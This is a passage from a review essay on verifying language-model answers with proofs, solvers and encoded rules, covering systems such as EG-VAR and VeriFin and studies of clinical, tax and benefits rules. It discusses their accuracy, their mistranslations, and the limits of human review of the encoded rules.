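The lead of 120 over 114 comes largely from the prepared goals. One of the six questions asks "which time" had the lowest magnitude in a table of earthquakes. The model with tools gave a time of day, 08:36, but the expected answer was a date. EG-VAR's goal already specified the date. In most of the other five, the model with tools appears to have dropped a condition or used the wrong rows, and in one case it counted 40 people instead of 14. A prepared goal contains the right conditions, so a proof of it can't omit them.

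The last row better shows how EG-VAR would perform in use, and there it did worse than the same model with the same tools. It gave no answer to eight questions and verified answers to the other 112, 11 of which differed from the expected answer. Ren attributes four of these to mistranslation, five to reasonable alternative readings and two to errors in the benchmark. Even if the alternative readings and benchmark errors count as correct, EG-VAR's total is 108 of 120. On ordinary tables, the proofs therefore made answers easier to audit but not more accurate overall.

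The four mistranslations are 3.3% of the 120 questions. In each case, the kernel accepted a valid proof of the wrong claim:

- For the number of hurricanes in September, the model required the month to be exactly "September", although the column had entries such as "September 1979". It counted 9 instead of 19.
- For the average value of the top five oil and gas companies, it averaged all of them.
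- For a difference in total goals between two footballers, it used the column for league goals.
- For the average prominence of high mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it left out the country.

In the last case, the model's own notes recorded a country filter that was missing from the goal, and software could catch that kind of mismatch. Claude Opus 4.7 mistranslated two questions, a rate of 1.7%. Ren reran only the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or given up on, so the 1.7% figure holds only if Opus would have matched Sonnet on the other 111.

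### Altered tables

A model may look up a value and then ignore it because it remembers a different one. To test this, Ren changed values in real tables so that they contradicted well-known facts. The changes were very large in one set of tables and 10% to 25% in another. The table shows how many of the 20 answers for each set agreed with the altered data.

| Changes | Model | No tools | Tools | EG-VAR |
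|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Very large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% to 25% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 10% to 25% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

In one case, the altered table gave Egypt a population of 12. Sonnet looked up this value and Yemen's population of 25,252,000, but answered that Egypt's population was larger. It did this in all three attempts, and again when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR's answer has to be part of a proof from the attested values, so it could only answer "Yemen" or abstain.

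Only Sonnet fell to between 80% and 90% with tools, and this result rests on very few examples. Each set of 20 questions covers ten pairs, such as Egypt and Yemen, with two questions about each. All four of Sonnet's failures with tools in the first set were about two pairs of countries. Ren had predicted failures in at least three of the five subject areas, found them in one, and then designed the second set with smaller changes. In that set, Sonnet with tools failed on one question about Egypt and Yemen and one about the economies of Madrid and Berlin.

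These goals were also written in advance, but that matters less here. When Sonnet wrote the goals itself for the first set, all 20 answers still agreed with the altered tables. The questions were simple comparisons, which are easier to translate than many of the 120.

### Formulas, units and periods in VeriFin

Company filings with machine-readable labels, like those in FinVerify's second test, also suit this approach. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses the labels in XBRL, a filing format, to check numerical answers that a language model has already given. It tests whether an answer is consistent with the filing by using a logic solver rather than producing a Lean proof.

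In VeriFin, a model first proposes a plan that names the required figures, periods, units and formula. Ordinary software then looks for a filed figure that matches each item in the plan, and uses the filed value even if the model read a different one. The formula must come from one of four sources: an operation stated in the question, the company's own declaration of which items make up a total, a registry of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. If VeriFin can't find a required figure or an authoritative formula, it abstains.

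Suppose the question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. The total should therefore be $62,151 million. In general, if x stands for the filed values, f for the formula and c for the answer being checked, VeriFin accepts the answer when

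|f(x) − c| ≤ τ,

where τ is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports, or $0.5 million here. Once every value is fixed, the solver's task is only a calculation and a comparison. The difficult part is choosing the right figures and formula.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. On Qwen3-30B's answers to the largest set, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. The next table shows VeriFin's results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models.

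| Question set | Questions | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

XBRLFiling is the weakest evidence. Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same declared totals that VeriFin uses as formulas, so the answer key and the checker largely match by design. GPT-5.5 also got only three of the 600 questions wrong. Of the 40 answers VeriFin rejected, 37 were correct, so with a strong model most of its rejections were false alarms.

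The other two sets are more independent, although 19 of the registry's 59 metrics are specific to FinanceBench. On that set, the judge accepted 57 of GPT-5.5's correct answers and nine wrong ones. VeriFin accepted none of those nine, but it accepted only 34 correct answers. On TAT-DQA, the judge accepted 31 wrong answers. Whether VeriFin's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong figure does compared with the effort of having a person review the answers it doesn't accept.

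The zeros are also less certain in the smaller samples. For two of the weaker models, VeriFin accepted only ten answers on FinanceBench. With ten correct answers out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy extends down to 69%.

VeriFin can misread a question too. In one case it checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. But it compares two numbers from separate processes, so a misreading usually makes them disagree, and VeriFin rejects a correct answer. A wrong answer passes only if it matches the wrong calculation, for instance because both used the same wrong year. EG-VAR has no second number to compare, so if it misreads a question, it can prove and publish the wrong answer. A second, independent translation of each question might therefore help a system like EG-VAR. Ren built a version that requires separate translations to agree but didn't test it.

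### Curation, free text and false data

Someone has to define what the data mean before either system can work. VeriFin's registry has 126 financial concepts and 59 metrics. EG-VAR needs lifts for every table, and a single table of country populations has 63 of them. Ren argues that this work is acceptable because people can audit a table's lifts once and reuse them for every later question. The main test doesn't show this benefit, since it used 120 tables with one question each.

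The audit was also less thorough than the word suggests. One language model wrote the lifts, another criticised them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Lean can't verify that a lift is true, because a lift is an axiom. Ren reviewed overall patterns of failure but didn't edit individual entries. For high-stakes use, somebody who knows the data should read the lifts.

Both systems have so far handled a narrow range of data. EG-VAR has been tested only on single tables, and about 88% of its questions needed just one tool result. VeriFin handles only numerical questions about company filings. Free text is harder because no fixed operation can extract its meaning. *EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) checks claims such as "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality" by translating them into database queries. The database does the counting, but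 a language model decides whether each review is a complaint. The best version did well on a benchmark of 32 claims, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on F1, which combines missed and false detections, but this doesn't guarantee that it will judge a new claim correctly.

A proof also cannot correct false data. EG-VAR's perfect score on the altered tables included verified answers that are false in the real world, such as Yemen having more people than Egypt. Sonnet's answer was true of the real countries but contradicted the table. EG-VAR's behaviour is clearly better when the question is about what a record contains. When the record may be wrong, a warning that the value looks implausible would be more useful. Even that warning would not catch the potassium of 5.1 entered as 6.1, because 6.1 is plausible.

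A second source can sometimes expose such an error, but it can also introduce conflicting data. In ordinary logic, two contradictory axioms make every statement provable, so two laboratory records with different values could justify any conclusion. EG-VAR keeps claims about the world separate from Lean's ordinary logical statements, which is meant to stop a contradiction in the data from spreading. Ren doesn't present this protection as a theorem. The grades could also help, by lowering a claim from verified to supported when sources disagree, but Ren hasn't yet tested EG-VAR with more than one source.

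## Whether the program says what the rule meant

An encoded rule is a *faithful formalisation* of a written rule if both lead to the same conclusion in every case the written rule covers. If R is the written rule as its authors meant it and F is the encoded version, F is faithful when

F(x) = R(x) for every case x that R covers.

Software can compute F(x) for any case. But R exists only in ordinary language, so a person has to work out R(x) by reading the rule. A proof that F matches R needs both in formal notation, and once somebody formalises R, the same doubt applies to the formalised version.

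Program E, which allows 70 days instead of 7, passes every check described so far. Its syntax, operators and types are valid. PRIME's gate would authorise its conclusion and Lean would accept a proof of it, because both would rely on the same wrongly encoded rule. Real systems have failed in the same way. PRIME enforced model-written rules that omitted deadline extensions, and EG-VAR proved answers to the 3.3% of questions that its model had mistranslated.

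Sometimes the written rule is incomplete. Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025), in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, put a protocol for treating anaemia in dialysis patients into a model's prompt as explicit rules. The model followed the protocol in all 300 simulated cases, compared with 96 of 300 under a loosely worded prompt. But the printed rules don't cover every patient. They set one iron dose for patients with a transferrin saturation below 20% and ferritin below 200 ng/mL (both tests measure iron), and another for patients with a saturation of 20% to 29% and ferritin of 200 to 800. A patient with a saturation of 15% and ferritin of 500 fits neither rule, nor any other in the paper. Djinnlang's requirement that a specification cover every permitted input would expose this gap, but only a clinician can say how such a patient should be treated.

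### Correcting a model's diagnostic rules

The most obvious remedy is for an expert to read the encoded rule and correct it. In an early study of this kind, *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (January 2025), Kim and Wang gave three models the criteria for mood disorders from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, and had them write Datalog programs. They ran the programs on 30 invented patients and also asked the models to diagnose the same patients directly. The table shows how many diagnoses were correct.

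| Model | Direct diagnosis | Uncorrected program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 | 9 |

Gemini's program also gave four patients both the right diagnosis and a wrong one. So two of the three models did much better without a program, and the third did equally well either way.

Each program departed from the manual differently. GPT-4o's program checked only past episodes, so it returned no diagnosis for a patient whose first episode was a mixed one, which combines manic and depressive symptoms. Under ICD-11, this patient has bipolar I disorder. The program also defined a mixed episode as a manic episode plus a depressive one, but the manual gives mixed episodes their own symptom thresholds. Gemini's program ignored patients' histories and diagnosed some patients with two disorders that exclude each other. Llama's program compared a count of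 symptoms with a threshold that isn't in the manual. It diagnosed bipolar I disorder in 25 of the 30 patients, but only eight of them had it.

Kim and Wang then corrected GPT-4o's program themselves, adding 57 lines to the original 107 and removing 10. Most of the new lines dealt with the medical definitions of episodes. The corrected program was right for all 30 patients, but this is weak evidence because the answer key came from the researchers' own program, which they had checked against the manual. The study shows that programs from 2024 models needed substantial medical correction, but not how many of the errors a clinician would find by reading the code.

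Newer models write valid notation more reliably, but valid notation is weak evidence that the medicine is right. In *Agentic Generation of Structured Clinical Specifications for Digital Healthcare Services*, Guindani, Camilli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn medical documents into decision trees for adjusting ventilators and anaesthetic pumps. GPT-5 mini's trees were all well formed at the first attempt, while 18 of Gemini's 40 were not. A syntax checker sent faulty trees back for up to three attempts, after which 78 of the 80 trees were well formed. Yet two physicians who rated the trees' medical content gave the two models similar scores, averaging between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5 for the ventilator trees and between 2.4 and 2.7 for the anaesthesia trees.

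Guindani and colleagues also ran the 40 ventilator trees on a simulated patient. In 25 cases (62.5%), the tree stabilised at least as many vital signs as a physician had. This test measures something slightly different from faithfulness, because a tree could depart from the guideline and still stabilise the patient.

### Rules that can overrule the model

A mistranslated rule does more damage when the model can't override it. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 clinical systems that combine a language model with rules or other structured medical knowledge, and ranks the designs by how much authority the structured part has.

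| Design | Role of the rules or structured knowledge | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Software processes the model's output without checking it | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | The rules go into the model's prompt | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | The model receives curated facts but writes the final answer | 26% |
| Iterative validation | Software can reject an answer and make the model try again | 40% |

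The improvements come from the 14 studies that reported a comparison. These studies differed in their tasks, measures and baselines, so the trend doesn't establish that giving rules more authority makes a system more accurate. The review also rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias in its text but rates 15 of them low in its table. It gives the largest improvement as 125.6% in the text, but the table lists a gain of 226%. The percentages are therefore a poor basis for choosing a design.

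The most common failure in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review, found in eight studies, was encoded knowledge that had fallen behind current medical evidence. A formalisation that is faithful when an expert approves it can therefore be wrong a year later if the guideline changes. With iterative validation, an outdated rule would reject an up-to-date answer. Keeping rules current can also be slow, since experts on one cancer-staging system needed 18 months for the initial encoding.

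### Test cases and the branches they miss

Test cases check an encoded rule against answers people have worked out separately, but they have to be well chosen. For the potassium rule, readings 2 and 100 days old would not distinguish a limit of 7 days from one of 70. Readings 7 and 8 days old would expose any wrong whole-number limit.

The largest recent test concerns US tax forms, which split the rules into numbered cells with an instruction for each. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) uses models to translate each computed cell into a function, producing more than 10,000 lines of Lean. The system runs the functions on sample tax returns, compares every cell with its expected value, and has the model rewrite the function for any cell that is wrong. Han and colleagues then tested the finished program on accountant-written returns that the system had not used for repair.

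The next table gives the share of 2025 returns that were correct in every cell. "General debugging" means the model revised the program using feedback from running it, without being directed to particular cells.

| Model | No program, with web search | First translation | General debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0% | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
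| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.0% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Feedback from test cases clearly helped the two Claude models, though directing it to individual cells helped less than general debugging. On 2024 returns, however, GPT-6's first translation was already perfect, and general debugging lowered its score to 86.3%. The comparison with the first column is only approximate. The scores in that column are all multiples of 2% and the others are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that Han and colleagues scored the two groups on different numbers of returns.

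Even a perfect score leaves part of the program untested. One cell limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers the limit is $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 therefore has a limit of $25,000. If a model had written 3% instead of 30%, that person's limit would be $38,500, and if they had paid $30,000 in state taxes, they would deduct all of it instead of $25,000. No test return with an income under $500,000 could reveal the mistake.

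Programmers call each side of an if-then choice a *branch*. For 2024, the returns that Han and colleagues used for repair reached 94.6% of cells but only 44.0% of branches. The final test returns reached 73.1% of branches, so errors in the remaining 26.9% could not affect the score.

A formal comparison can cover those branches. Han and colleagues used Claude Code to compare 50 of the functions that Opus 5.5 had written with reference versions. It proved 43 pairs equivalent for all inputs and, for each of the other seven, found an input on which the two versions gave different results. Six of the seven differences were errors by Opus, so 12% of the sampled functions were wrong for some taxpayer, even though Opus's repaired programs had computed about 98% of cell values correctly on the test returns. The seventh came from an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000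 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000.

### Comparing independent translations

That last error was discovered because two versions of a rule disagreed. When no reference exists, a system can have a model translate the rule twice and abstain if the results differ.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented tax cases. The cases depend on nine sections of the US tax code, which the dataset's creators had edited to remove ambiguity. In one condition, the model translated both the statutes and the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. In another, people had already translated the statutes, so the model translated only the facts and was given five similar cases as examples.

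Jurayj and colleagues assigned each error a dollar cost. Overstating the tax costs the full excess. Understating it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the amount owed costs 20% of the shortfall. Other shortfalls cost nothing, and abstaining costs $270, the average American's cost of filing. For someone who owes $20,000, an answer of $23,000 would cost $3,000, an answer of $10,000 would cost $2,000, and an answer of $16,000 would cost nothing.

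| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, same, two results must agree | 31 | 5 | 64 | $180.23 |
| GPT-5, translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, same, two results must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
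| GPT-4.1, same, two results must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

GPT-5 improved most when people had translated the statutes. Part of that advantage comes from the test, because the answer key was calculated with the same human translations. If a translation misstates the law, a program that uses it is still marked correct.

The value of a second translation depends on which errors it catches. GPT-4.1's five abstentions account for $13.50 of its average cost of $247.99, so its wrong answers cost $234.49 per case. Requiring the two translations to agree reduced that to $2.28. For GPT-5, wrong answers cost $2.28 per case with or without the second translation. The three errors it removed apparently cost nothing under this pricing, while the extra abstentions added $13.50. The paper's discussion credits the $15.78 result to requiring agreement, but its results table gives that figure for a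 single translation. All these costs depend on a few expensive cases, and the 90% margin of error on GPT-4.1's $247.99 is larger than the figure itself.

Agreement between two translations is also weaker evidence than it looks. When GPT-5 translated the statutes, 13 of its 66 answers (20%) were wrong. Among the 36 answers on which two translations agreed, five (14%) were wrong. Both translations came from one model with one prompt, so they could share a misreading. Requiring the program's answer to match the model's direct answer might reduce this problem. With GPT-4.1 and human-translated statutes, that requirement produced 47 right answers, no wrong ones and 53 abstentions. With GPT-5, five wrong answers still passed.

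### Linking each clause to its source

A reviewer can work faster if each part of a program points to the text it came from. Tax forms make this easy because every function corresponds to one numbered cell. Han and colleagues manually checked how their software extracted cells from federal forms and forms from 11 states, and found no mistakes. The link shows the reviewer which instruction to compare with the function, but someone still has to compare them.

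Medical sources are rarely so tidy. In *SafeDischarge*, an MIT master's thesis, Reyes (2026) designed DischargeDSL, a language for the instructions that patients take home after coronary bypass surgery. A program has only six fields. Four set whether to include instructions on a wound dressing, shoulder movement, the blood thinner warfarin, and diuretics. The other two give the reason for taking warfarin and the target range for a clotting test. Fixed templates turn the program into text for the patient, so a clinician can review six values instead of a page of prose.

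SafeDischarge fills in these fields using a language model that must cite entries in the patient's record for each value. Software checks that the cited text exists, and the clinician can see it highlighted. The software accepts a citation that is at least 90% similar to the record, so a long citation with one wrong digit could pass. Even an exact citation may not support the chosen value, as in PRIME's test on free text.

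Reyes compared the model's choices with the instructions that hospital clinicians had originally written, using between 300 and 391 patients for each topic.

| Instruction | Patients who originally received it | Of these, model included it | Other patients for whom model included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound dressing | 15 | 15 | 142 |
| Shoulder movement | 50 | 50 | 81 |
| Warfarin | 8 | 6 | 32 |
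| Diuretics | 5 | 5 | 356 |

The model missed very few instructions, mainly because it included so many. It chose the diuretics instruction for 361 of 391 patients, only five of whom had originally received it. Reyes considers a missing instruction worse than an extra one because a clinician can remove the extra one. That is reasonable if clinicians have time to do so, but Reyes also warns in the thesis that too many safety checks can cause tired clinicians to overlook errors. No clinician reviewed the system's output, so having clinicians verify these programs is still an untested design goal.

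The answer key may be partly to blame, since Reyes found the original instructions inconsistent and doubts that they are a reliable standard. DischargeDSL's fields came from patterns in past instructions, and nobody supplied a written rule for when a patient needs each one. Some variations, such as a lifting limit of 5 or 10 pounds, seem to reflect the clinician's preference. Until the hospital decides what its rule is, there is no rule for the program to match, and citations to the patient's record can't supply one.

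### False authority

A serious objection is that checking a program can make a wrong rule more convincing. People who would discount a chatbot's guess may trust a result that comes with a proof or a neat chain of reasoning.

Gemou and Lamprou (2025) give an example in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, though they present it as a strength. In their system, McCoy, a model turns medical literature into logical rules, and a solver applies the rules and prints its reasoning. In one printed explanation for a diagnosis of chickenpox, the solver derives a mild fever from loss of appetite and then a high fever from the mild one. Every step follows from the rules, but loss of appetite isn't evidence of a high fever. McCoy was right for 95% of chickenpox cases in a public dataset and for all cases of pneumonia and the common cold, so the problem wasn't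 visible in its accuracy. McCoy also can't abstain, because the rules require the solver to return at least one diagnosis and let it assume symptoms that the patient hasn't reported.

A wrong rule also repeats the same error across cases. In the 2024 tax test, GPT-5.5's program computed 91.4% of cells correctly after cell-by-cell repair, but only 35.3% of returns were entirely correct. The main cause was a faulty refund function, which made the return wrong for every taxpayer owed a refund. If a model answered each case separately, its errors would probably be more scattered.

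The usual reply, which has some merit, is that people can inspect an explicit rule and correct it once for all cases. Correcting the refund function would remove that error from every affected return. A doctor can see from McCoy's explanation exactly which link to delete, even if the explanation would mislead a patient. If a model had only answered "chickenpox", the doctor would have had no rule to correct.

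Medical calculators are the best evidence for this reply. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a test by Goodell and colleagues in which agents worked either unaided or with task-specific calculators. The calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents. The calculators also worked better than document retrieval or a code interpreter. A developer can check a fixed calculator's formula once, whereas an agent with a code interpreter may write the formula again for each patient.

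Models can now write the calculators too, so there is more to check. *AgentMD* describes a collection of more than 2,000 that a model produced from medical abstracts. The researchers examined only 100 of them by hand, and these passed 91.6% of their tests. That is a good rate for a first draft, but a faulty calculator gives wrong results to every patient whose case triggers the fault.

The reply therefore depends on somebody doing the inspection. In public benefits, a wrong rule could deny food or medical care to a whole group of people. Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments with model-written rules for Medicaid and the US food assistance programme SNAP. The models converted policy into code more successfully when the prompts were detailed and the policy was simple. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* lists human review of the output as a requirement.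 The Beeck Center released its report in March 2025, so current models may well do better.

None of these studies measures how often reviewers notice mistakes in an encoded rule. A simple, direct test would be to plant errors in a program, such as a 70 in place of a 7, give clinicians or benefits officers the program and its source text, and count how many errors they find.
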